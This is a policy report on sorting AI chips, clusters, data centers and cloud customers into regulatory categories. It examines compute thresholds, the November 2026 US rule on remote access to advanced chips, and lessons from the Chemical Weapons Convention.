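# Can zoning of AI computing infrastructure leave commercial AI unrestricted?

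## What zoning of computing infrastructure means

Infrastructure zoning regulates artificial intelligence through the machines that run it. A government sorts chips, clusters, sites or cloud services into strategic and ordinary categories and attaches different legal duties to each. The strategic category carries heavy duties such as licensing, inspection, security standards or reporting. The ordinary category, which covers standard commercial cloud service, should stay free of them. The idea appeals to governments that want to watch the few largest AI projects closely without slowing down every business that rents a server. Parts of it are already law. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued a rule on rented computing power. The rule combines a threshold of scale with a test of who the customer is (National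 Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

Data centers can also be subject to zoning in its older sense, municipal land-use zoning, which governs where a building may stand and how it may affect its neighbors. The American Planning Association's *Managing AI Build-Out in a Winner-Take-Most World* advises local governments to treat data centers as a distinct use and to distinguish projects by features such as floor area and energy or water demand. St. Louis planners took roughly this approach in a draft published in February 2026. According to St. Louis Magazine's *St. Louis city planners lay out draft plan*, the draft defined micro sites of up to 5 megawatts, standard sites of 5 to 75, and large-load sites above 75, which were allowed only in the most intensive industrial districts. By June the planning commission had lowered the threshold for large-load sites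 to 30 megawatts, as St. Louis Magazine's *St. Louis planners advance regulations restricting major data centers to industrial areas* reported. A September city notice, *Mayor Cara Spencer signs Board Bill 49 on data centers* (2026), reported the signing that made the bill law. The size classes don't depend on what the machines compute, so a bank's archive and a cluster that trains AI models fall in the same class if they draw the same power.

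### The machines and their work

An accelerator is a chip built for AI calculations. Analysts usually use the Nvidia H100, launched in 2023, as the standard for comparison. They convert a mix of different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing power. Fast networking equipment connects accelerators into a cluster. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) defines a cluster as any amount of computing power that can be viewed as a single system, even if its parts are far apart.

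Some companies own their clusters, but most AI developers rent. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins distinguish private clusters, which a company keeps for its own work or leases to another, from the public cloud, which serves many customers on demand. They use "public" to mean open to the public, as in "public house", not government-run. Renters use the chips remotely, over a network the provider controls, so the provider can refuse a customer, cut one off or count the hours used. It is therefore convenient to require providers to run know-your-customer checks, which establish who the customer is, who owns it and, in stricter versions, what it does with the machines.

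Training is computation that creates or changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. It includes fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model to a new task and takes much less computation. Inference is running a finished model to produce outputs, such as a reply in a chat or a flag on a suspicious insurance claim. Training and inference have different building requirements. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) describes training as tightly coupled and hard to relocate because the chips must stay synchronized. It says operators can replicate inference in many places as long as they keep it near its users.

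Inference probably uses more computing than training. Running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, far fewer than training it, but popular services answer enormous numbers of requests. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates from Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business that inference makes up 80 to 90 percent of the load. Those estimates date from 2021 or before and come from vendors describing their own business, so the share today may well differ. If it is still close to that, a scheme that put heavy duties on inference would affect most of what businesses do with AI.

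The size of a training run is the number of FLOP it performs, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. That total is the number of chips, times each chip's peak speed, times the share of that speed the run achieves, times the run's length in seconds. An H100 chip peaks at about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Sastry and colleagues assume that a real run achieves 30 percent of that peak, or roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a single H100 would take over ten thousand years to perform that many.

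### Why governments want categories

Hardware is the easiest input to an AI system for a state to control. Anyone can copy a dataset, an algorithm or a set of weights once it has been released or leaked. But a chip is in one place, and computing power that one user is using is unavailable to others. Large clusters are also hard to hide. By Sastry and colleagues' figures, 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the building around such a cluster can cost billions of dollars and needs permits and a power supply. Whoever holds the chips can deny others access to them, and a regulator can total their computing power because chip speeds are measurable.

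Few companies make AI chips. Nvidia leads in design, TSMC of Taiwan leads in fabrication, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. Lehdonvirta and colleagues describe this supply chain and also counted where six large cloud providers offered AI chips in October 2023. The providers had 187 cloud regions (groups of linked data centers near a named city) in 39 countries. Nine of those regions offered Nvidia's H100, and eight of the nine were in the United States. The count is three years old, leaves out Google's own AI chips and does not record how many chips each region had, so it shows how the concentration began more than where it stands now.

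Governments also treat the largest sites as a security matter. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* argues that when a data center for frontier AI (the most capable current models) is built abroad, its location, host country, ownership and workloads create risks that ordinary commercial siting decisions don't account for.

The reason for applying the duties in advance still needs explaining, because policymakers prefer to penalize most harms afterwards. Sastry and colleagues call controls on computing a blunt tool and would keep them for harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards, such as catastrophes and threats to national security. If that is right, the controls need a limit on what they cover, and defining categories is one way to set it.

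An outsider can see the size of a site much more easily than its use. A satellite picture can show a data center, but not which models it hosts. To find that out, a state needs reports from the owner, who has to separate AI jobs from the other work that most data centers do. Sastry and colleagues grant that this raises privacy concerns. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects much more strongly. It calls limiting or denying computing power to the domestic economy "senseless", and it argues that chips designed to examine their own computations would be at least a government-mandated vulnerability and at worst a surveillance backdoor. That objection is strong against schemes that inspect computations, but much weaker against a rule that counts chips or hours. The paper also allows that regulating at the level of the data center can serve some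 domestic aims.

### Leaving small-scale computing out

Sastry and colleagues want governments to exclude small-scale AI computing, and all computing on non-AI chips, from these controls. They warn that controls could intrude on privacy, expose commercial secrets and concentrate power, but much of that damage becomes serious only if the controls apply to computing of every kind and scale. The controls can be narrower because the hardware in question is a small fraction of the total. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data center AI chips made up less than 1 percent of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

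Price does more to separate the largest buyers of computing capacity from everyone else. Renting enough capacity for 10²⁶ operations would have cost "no less than $100 million" in 2024, they write, which is more than any consumer, university lab or start-up could afford. If anything, that figure is low. Their footnote calculates the cost of a run the size of GPT-4's, which they put at a fifth of 10²⁶ operations, and applying the same rent and utilization to the full amount gives about $520 million. Know-your-customer checks on direct buyers of that much capacity would place almost no burden on consumers' privacy, and a provider could use information it already has about chip hours, chip types and how the chips are networked.

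Regulators have written similar exclusions into rules. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS has since rescinded, was a worldwide licensing plan for American chip exports. It exempted low amounts of computing power that presented no significant national security risk, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusion lets some real risks through. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, a model with public weights, using one GPU and $200. Controls on large clusters would not reach a dangerous model made with so little hardware. Better chips and algorithms also keep reducing the hardware that any given capability needs, so a fixed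 threshold will miss more capabilities over time, and a determined group might one day link enough gaming chips to pose a risk. Sastry and colleagues propose reviewing thresholds at least once a year and leaving small dangerous models to other kinds of policy. That seems reasonable, but it depends on someone writing those other policies.

Commercial users also face a problem at the largest scales. Most small-scale computing is harmless business, but many commercial services are large. One with millions of users may run on as many chips as a frontier training run, so it can't be exempted for being small. A few years ago, one could have argued that regulators could ignore inference at any size because capability came from training. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives this as the reason why governing computing power has meant governing training, and adds that it held "for a time". Developers now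 get better results by using more computation while a model runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary as a result.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers having cloud providers track very large inference workloads, such as those that use more computation than training the model did. According to the paper, this would be more intrusive than monitoring for large training runs, because providers would have to learn something about what their customers are doing.

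### Four tests of a restriction

A minister who says that a scheme leaves business unrestricted and a cloud customer who complains about it can both be right, because "restrict" covers several things. Four questions separate them:

1. Does the law forbid the activity?
2. Does the customer or its provider need permission first?
3. Does the activity bear cost, delay or disclosure?
4. Does it suffer indirectly, through higher prices, scarce capacity or lost customers?

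The second and third can apply separately. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the November 2026 rule requires a license for some transactions and also requires suppliers to ask whether the customers of relevant foreign data centers have ties to China or other listed countries. A customer with no such ties needs no permission but may still have to show who owns it.

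A rule can indirectly harm firms it doesn't mention. A provider that hires compliance staff may raise all its prices to cover the expense. If licensing delays a new data center by a year, nobody can rent from it during that year. A foreign buyer that dislikes a provider's questions may switch to a supplier that asks fewer. A lawyer can answer the first two questions from the text of a rule. Answering the third requires some knowledge of how providers carry out the rule, and answering the fourth requires market data, which is not yet available for a new rule.

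### Four invented customers

The four customers below are invented. The power figures are based on the 10.2 kilowatts that Sastry and colleagues give for a machine with eight H100s, excluding cooling, storage and networking. The rent uses their 2024 estimate of $5.60 per chip-hour on a three-year contract. Someone renting for three weeks would pay more, and prices have changed since 2024, so the last column is useful only for comparing the four customers.

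| Invented customer | H100s | Work | Power | Rent per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | 64 | Runs a claims model | 0.08 MW | $60,000 |
| Start-up | 1,000 | Fine-tunes an open model for three weeks | 1.3 MW | $0.9 million |
| Chatbot firm | 50,000 | Serves a chatbot, trains nothing | 64 MW | $47 million |
| Frontier developer | 100,000 | Trains a frontier model | 128 MW | $94 million |

An ordinary category is meant for businesses like the insurer. A ban or a license requirement is unlikely to apply to it, so the third and fourth tests matter most. Because its claims files contain medical and financial details, any duty to reveal what it computes would be a greater burden than one would expect for a business with 64 chips.

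The start-up adapts an open model, one whose weights anyone can download. This changes the model's weights, so it is a form of training. At 30 percent utilization, three weeks of this training takes about 5.4 × 10²³ operations, roughly half a percent of 10²⁶. It would fall under a rule that applied to all training, but not under one limited to very large training runs.

The frontier developer would pass 10²⁶ operations in about 39 days, and a scheme that didn't cover it would have little point. The developer is also a commercial company, so even a perfectly targeted scheme would restrict some commercial activity.

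The last case, the chatbot firm, is the hard one. It only sells a service to the public, using half as many chips as the frontier developer. If it used those chips for training instead, and their network were fast enough, it would reach 10²⁶ operations in about eleven weeks. Its provider knows whether the network is fast enough, but a regulator would have to ask.

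## Where a line between categories can be drawn

A legal category needs a unit, the thing a regulator measures to decide who owes which duties. Rules and proposals for AI computing have defined this unit as the chip, the cluster, the site, the customer or the use.

### The chip

American export controls start from the chip. BIS rates each one by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

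An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length, 8, gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,832. At 16 bits the chip is half as fast but each operation counts double, so the result hardly changes. A chip's TPP is its highest score at any bit length. A chip tuned for 4-bit inference can therefore have a high TPP without being any better at training, which developers usually do at 8 or 16 bits.

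A chip's manufacturer knows its total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth, and a laboratory can check them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the review of some exports to China of chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. It requires an independent American laboratory to test samples from every shipment. AMD's MI325X, which BIS names as a qualifying chip, is just under the TPP limit at 20,919, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

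A chip threshold applies regardless of how many chips a buyer has or what they are for. The insurer's 64 H100s fall in the same category as the frontier developer's 100,000, so both buyers need a license if they are in a country where one is required. The threshold also misses large numbers of slower chips working together, and chips redesigned to stay under it. The first American rule, issued in October 2022, controlled only chips that were fast and had fast connections to other chips. Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 to comply and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) brought those chips under control. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the 2023 rule replaced the connection speed test with a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area. The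 rule also created a "gray zone" of chips that sellers must report to BIS before shipping.

### The cluster

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power sets its threshold at 12 million. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them are enough to cross the threshold, or 95 servers with eight chips each. It takes fewer of the newer chips, and National Law Review calculates the number as 334 for Nvidia's B200 and 223 for its B300.

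The table shows how long a company with 758 H100s would take to complete several training runs. At the 16-bit speed given earlier, and with 40 percent utilization instead of 30, the cluster performs 758 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4, or about 3 × 10¹⁷, operations a second. Each time in the table is the size of the training run divided by that speed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives the size estimates for GPT-2 and GPT-4. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives those for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models with public weights.

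| Training run | Operations | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 × 10²¹ | Under 2 hours |
| Round figure | 10²⁴ | 39 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 5 months |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | 6 months |
| Round figure | 10²⁵ | Just over a year |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 years |
| Round figure | 10²⁶ | 10½ years |

A company with a cluster of this size can train a respectable model in a few months and fine-tune almost any model, but training a frontier model would take too long to be useful. At the 2024 rent used earlier, the cluster would cost about $37 million a year, and its servers would draw about a megawatt. The companies near the threshold are therefore well-funded start-ups, smaller cloud providers and large businesses that run their own AI services. Frontier developers have at least a hundred times as many chips. Raising the threshold tenfold would exempt many of the smaller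 companies without exempting any frontier developer.

The American threshold is still defensible, because BIS had a different target. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* calls 760 H100s "a very small cluster" and counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips in its own model of frontier training. But it considers the low threshold useful because it also catches large inference deployments, which Chinese companies need to offer their models at scale. A regulator worried only about dangerous training runs would not have this reason to set the threshold so low.

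A cluster's operator knows how many chips it has and how they are connected, but an outsider can't see the connections and so can't easily tell where one cluster ends and another begins. President Biden's 2023 order dealt with this by counting machines as a cluster only if they were in one data center and joined by a fast network. The November 2026 rule instead counts "linked data centers" together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes these as including digitally connected sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. This makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between buildings. But ordinary cloud providers also balance workloads and replicate data, mostly to keep a service running when one site fails. A broad reading of the definition could combine the capacity of sites that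 no one would use for a single training run, while a narrow one would let a developer rent several separate clusters just under the threshold.

### The site

A regulator can measure a data center from outside, using power bills, planning files and satellite pictures. According to National Law Review, BIS guidance of May 2025 directed exporters to look harder at data centers above 10 megawatts. That is enough power for about 7,800 H100s, excluding cooling, so a cluster at the 12 million threshold would use only a tenth of it. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose both their chip imports and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A regulator could then compare the two figures and question any site that draws far more power than its declared chips need.

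This kind of observation works best on giant sites. ChinaTalk used data from the research group Epoch AI to follow sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia. It had to infer who the tenants were, but they are probably Chinese. The sites added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. Three sites in Johor accounted for roughly 94 percent of the overseas capacity that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

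A large building often has many tenants, and obligations placed on the building affect them all. A bank that keeps its records there could face new security checks or higher rent because another tenant trains models. Strategic work done in a small building, or spread thinly across several buildings, would go unnoticed.

### The customer

The November 2026 rule counts computing power toward its threshold of 12 million TPP only when it serves companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another listed country. A French chatbot firm could rent 50,000 chips without bringing its provider any closer to the threshold. Customer identity therefore does much more than the amount of computing power to keep ordinary business out of the licensing requirement. A provider can compare customers' answers to its know-your-customer checks with company registers.

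However, Chinese ownership is a poor guide to what a company does. A Chinese-owned retailer that runs a large customer service bot counts the same as a Chinese AI laboratory. BIS evidently recognized part of this problem, since it excluded computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest items such as videos and products.

Ownership is also easier to hide than a building. ChinaTalk cites Megaspeed as a sign that computing capacity already reaches Chinese firms through intermediaries. The company has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and is under criminal investigation in the United States. A nationality test also leaves out every dangerous project run by a company from an unlisted country. Such a test suits a government that wants to slow a rival, but a government that fears accidents or misuse would need to look at its own companies too.

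### The use

How computing infrastructure is used comes closest to what governments want to control. A rule can classify use by quantity, such as the number of operations in a training run, or by kind. Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations and official approval for those above 10²². The 758-chip cluster would reach 10²² operations in about nine hours.

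*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for counting compute. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from general data. The European Union's AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. The start-up described earlier uses 5.4 × 10²³ operations for fine-tuning, so depending on the definition, it could be well above a threshold of 10²² or outside the rule.

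The 2023 order considered both the amount of computation and the kind of model, setting a lower reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. AlphaFold 2 would have fallen below even that threshold. The recommender exclusion depends only on the kind of system, and its boundary is hard to enforce because the chips that rank videos can also run a model that writes text. ChinaTalk quotes the analyst Chris McGuire warning that a broad interpretation would turn the exclusion into a very large loophole.

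A regulator would have to rely on reports or technical checks to learn what a customer is computing. Belfield describes a proposal in which auditors send cryptographic challenges to random chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, not what it is computing. That protects commercial secrets, but a busy chip may be serving customers rather than training a model.

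### Thresholds in rules and proposals

The table lists the main thresholds for chips and clusters, converted to H100s by TPP where possible. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* gives the cluster figure from the 2023 order. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes one of several thresholds in the AI Diffusion Rule (officially BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025), the one above which BIS wanted a certificate before the first shipment. Tom's Hardware reported the thresholds in the March 2026 draft in *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs*, and the draft's withdrawal a little over a week later in *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*.

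| Rule or proposal | Threshold | In H100s | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, October 2023 | TPP of 4,800 per chip, lower for dense chips | One H100 is 3.3 times over | In force |
| US executive order, October 2023 | Cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second | About 50,000 | Revoked January 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, license-free amount, January 2025 | 26.9 million TPP per customer per year | About 1,700 | Never enforced; rescinded November 2026 |
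| AI Diffusion Rule, certificate before export, January 2025 | 253 million TPP | About 16,000 | Never enforced; rescinded November 2026 |
| MIRI draft agreement, 2025 | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | Proposal |
| US review policy for China, January 2026 | TPP under 21,000 and bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s per chip | One H100 is under the TPP limit | In force |
| US draft export rule, March 2026 | 1,000 and 200,000 GB300-class chips | About 3,400 and 680,000 | Withdrawn |
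| US rule on rented computing, November 2026 | 12 million aggregate TPP for covered customers | 758 | In force |

The 2023 order's threshold is about 3,000 times the MIRI draft's, though both concern large-scale AI development. The order required only reports, which its drafters wanted from a handful of companies. By the 8-bit figure used here, even the chatbot firm's 50,000 chips would have fallen just short of its threshold. MIRI's draft would monitor clusters as part of a halt to advanced AI development, and it is meant to leave as little capacity unmonitored as possible. Sixteen H100s, the draft's threshold, could perform 10²² operations in about 18 days. The insurer's 64 chips would be well above that threshold, but they are below every other cluster threshold in the table.

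### Why a fixed number ages

Unlike a threshold in number of chips, a threshold in TPP already accounts for faster chips. Twelve million TPP is roughly the same amount of computing whether 758 H100s or 223 B300s supply it. But as chips improve, that amount becomes cheaper and more companies can afford it, while the largest developers move further above it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that the computation used to train notable and frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024.

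Developers are also finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. The same article cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the computing budget every nine months. Those estimates predate most of today's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the current rate may be faster. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in a January 2025 essay that it was about fourfold a year. He is an interested party, and nobody has a precise figure, but either rate would shorten training considerably. A model that needs 10²⁵ operations to train today would take the 758-chip cluster just over a year. If the requirement halves every nine months, a developer could train an equally capable model three years from now in about 24 days on the same chips. If it falls fourfold a year, training would take about six days.

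*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the legal research institute LawAI, discusses earlier laws that drew lines in the wrong place. Lawmakers often can't write their real purpose into a rule, so they use a proxy, something easier to measure that usually goes along with it. A speed limit, for example, is a proxy for safe driving. A rule is misspecified when the proxy stops serving the purpose. An overinclusive rule covers conduct that lawmakers had no reason to regulate. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars defined them so broadly that it covered new models with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace it. An underinclusive rule leaves out conduct it was meant to cover. Congress wrote the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 for digital tape recorders and excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives. Within six years, a court had ruled that the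 law didn't apply to an early MP3 player.

Computing thresholds tend to cover a growing number of harmless companies as computing gets cheaper, and to miss more capable models as algorithms improve. The closest precedent LawAI gives is the American control of supercomputer exports, which measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The government raised the threshold from 195 MTOPS in 1991 to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, and then three more times in 2000, ending at 85,000. By the late 1990s anyone could link ordinary computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, so no threshold for single machines could work, but the government kept using MTOPS until 2006. LawAI judges that the controls were badly misspecified for nearly seven years.

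The comparison is imperfect because aggregate TPP counts linked machines together, which avoids the mistake that ruined MTOPS. Better algorithms are still a problem, because they change what a given TPP can achieve.

### Ways of keeping a threshold current

A regulator could index the threshold to a published figure, such as the size of the largest known training run, so that it moves automatically. Belfield says the 10²⁶ threshold was always meant to rise so that it affected only a few frontier systems. A rising threshold would spare ordinary firms as computing got cheaper. But if the threshold exists because models above a certain capability are dangerous, those models remain dangerous when they become cheap to train, and the threshold ought to fall. Scher and colleagues lean toward this view. They would set thresholds conservatively because nobody knows what scale of training produces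 a dangerous capability, and they expect the models trainable at any fixed scale to keep improving. An index can't both keep the category small and keep dangerous models inside it for long, so a legislature has to choose between these aims before it picks a formula.

Periodic review leaves the choice to officials, who can consider new evidence. LawAI recommends it but concedes that agencies often treat required reviews as a formality. Ordinary American rulemaking is slow because an agency must usually invite comments and wait 30 days after publishing a rule before it takes effect. Export controls are exempt from much of this process. BIS announced its controls on the A800 and H800 in October 2023 and, according to LawAI, put them into effect less than a week later. But rules that can change quickly are harder for businesses to plan around. Between January 2025 and November 2026, BIS issued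 the Diffusion Rule, announced that it wouldn't enforce it, changed the policy for China, withdrew a draft replacement and issued the rule on rented computing. A company planning a data center over several years might prefer a mediocre threshold that doesn't change.

Adding criteria makes a rule harder to evade only if exceeding any one of them triggers the restriction. The 2022 chip rule controlled only chips with both high speed and fast connections, so Nvidia needed to reduce only one of them to avoid it. Under the January 2026 policy for China, a chip must stay under limits on both processing speed and memory speed to qualify for the easier review. This design is harder to evade, but it puts more harmless products in the strategic category. For example, a commercial chip with unusually fast memory would lose the easier review even if its processing speed were modest.

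None of these repairs makes the number a good measure of danger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* therefore proposes using it as a filter for closer scrutiny, with a procedure for updating it. An ordinary firm caught by mistake loses a few days if it only has to answer some questions, but it could lose a contract if it has to wait for a license.

### The chemical weapons precedent

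The Chemical Weapons Convention has sorted a commercial industry into categories since 1997. Its drafters faced a similar difficulty, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have everyday uses. Thiodiglycol is a solvent in ballpoint ink and a precursor of mustard gas. Manufacturers use phosgene, a weapon of the First World War, to make plastics. Belfield mentions the convention's inspections in passing as a model for AI.

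Under the treaty, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Three lists, called schedules, determine which plants must declare their activities and accept routine inspections. The thresholds below are annual amounts from the treaty's Verification Annex.

| Category | Examples | Declaration above | Routine inspection above |
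|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | 100 grams in a research laboratory | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | BZ, amiton, thiodiglycol | 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, by chemical | 10 kilograms, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

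A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. The duties for bulk commercial chemicals are much lighter. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, must give 120 hours' notice before visiting a Schedule 3 plant, and the visit may last no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. No such plant may receive more than two inspections a year. The treaty also limits the combined number of inspections at each country's Schedule 3 and unlisted plants to three plus 5 percent of its declared sites per year, or 20 if that is lower. The OPCW reports carrying out 241 industry inspections worldwide in 2019.

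Article VI requires governments and the OPCW to apply these measures without hampering economic or technological development. Article XI adds that members may not maintain trade restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with the treaty. A member state can invoke these duties against another, which it couldn't do under a scheme that merely promised to leave business alone. The treaty still places a small burden on large commercial producers. A small paint maker may never hear of it, but a large phosgene plant has to file declarations every year and occasionally let inspectors in, though it doesn't need the OPCW's permission to operate.

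The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals have also become outdated, but its general ban covers chemicals that the lists miss. Members first changed the lists in November 2019, more than a year after attackers in Salisbury, England, used an unlisted Novichok nerve agent. Chlorine isn't listed because industry uses so much of it, but OPCW investigators found that it had been used as a weapon in Syria. Both uses were already illegal because the treaty bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. A computing threshold alone has no similar ban behind it, so a company that trains a dangerous model below the threshold breaks no law unless another law covers the model or the harm.

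AI computing differs from chemical production in three ways. A tonne of phosgene is as poisonous now as it was in 1997, while the same number of chip-hours produces a more capable model every year. Chemical inspectors can test samples for traces of substances that shouldn't be there, but a cluster that has trained a forbidden model can contain the same machines as one that has only answered customers' questions, so an inspector would need trustworthy records of the computation. And the company that runs a chemical plant usually decides what it makes, whereas a cloud provider's thousands of tenants decide what to run and can change it within minutes.

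AI hardware is easier to control in one respect, because so few companies make it. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each of the dual-use goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export controls, has between 6 and 59. But members of the chemical treaty had already agreed on what nobody should make, and Scher and colleagues, who want a comparable agreement for AI, acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

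## The American rule of November 2026 on rented computing power

Until November 2026, American export controls stopped a Chinese company from buying Nvidia's best chips but did not clearly stop it from renting the same chips in Malaysia. On November 19, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published an interim final rule to close that gap, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect the same day, but BIS is collecting comments until mid-January 2027 and may still revise it. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency also promised to keep promoting American technology abroad "for legitimate commercial purposes". The rule therefore needed ways to distinguish the renters it targeted from other renters.

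### How renting stayed legal

BIS had long treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. It took this position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that a provider who rents out computing power sends the customer no hardware, software or technology.

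In October 2023 BIS barred the export of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China or Macau. According to National Law Review, the text did not specify whether a chip was "for" a Chinese company that only rented it from a Malaysian owner. Developers built data centers in Southeast Asia to serve Chinese renters, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top importers of American AI chips. Some of those chips probably went on to China illegally, but Chinese companies had less reason to smuggle chips they could apparently rent legally.

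The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 moved part of the 2023 control into a new worldwide licensing system, but in May 2025 BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce that system. According to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), this left exporters unsure whether BIS had also suspended the 2023 control. BIS later confirmed that the 2023 control still applied to Chinese companies wherever they operated, but the rules on renting stayed unclear until November 2026.

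### What needs a license

The new control covers exports from the United States, shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A company needs a license when all of the following are true:

1. The item is an advanced AI chip, a server containing one, or related software or technology.
2. It is going to a data center outside the United States.
3. That data center, alone or with linked data centers, provides or will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to covered companies.
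4. The company making the shipment or transfer knows this, or is aware of a high probability of it.

A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the 22 countries under an American arms embargo. The group includes China, Russia and Iran, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that China includes Hong Kong for this purpose. The Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company is therefore covered. The Shanghai subsidiary of a German carmaker is apparently covered too, because its own headquarters are in China.

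The threshold is based on the computing capacity a customer rents, regardless of how long the rental lasts. As the rule is worded, a Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for six hours exceeds the threshold, but one that rents 700 for five years doesn't. At 40 percent utilization, the first company would get about 7 × 10²¹ operations and the second about 4 × 10²⁵, or twice the estimate for GPT-4's training run. A limit on chip-hours would have corresponded more closely to the size of the project, although a supplier would find chip-hours harder to predict at the time of sale.

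The license requirement applies to every controlled shipment to the data center, including chips that no covered company will use. Suppose a provider in Japan rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese laboratory and then orders 500 more for a Japanese bank. The data center already provides about 15.8 million TPP to a covered company, so the bank's chips seem to need a license too. The bank would then have to wait for BIS because of another tenant, even though it has no Chinese ties and its work is ordinary. A provider could avoid this by moving its covered customers to a separate data center, which Morrison Foerster suggests operators with several sites consider.

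Separating them is hard because the rule adds up capacity across linked data centers. Suppose the Japanese provider instead rents 400 H100s in Osaka to a Chinese game studio and 400 in Tokyo to a Chinese bank. Each contract covers 6.3 million TPP, for a total of 12.7 million. If the sites are unlinked, the provider is below the threshold at both. If they are linked, it stays below the threshold unless it must count the two customers together. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds that the rule doesn't clearly resolve whether it must.

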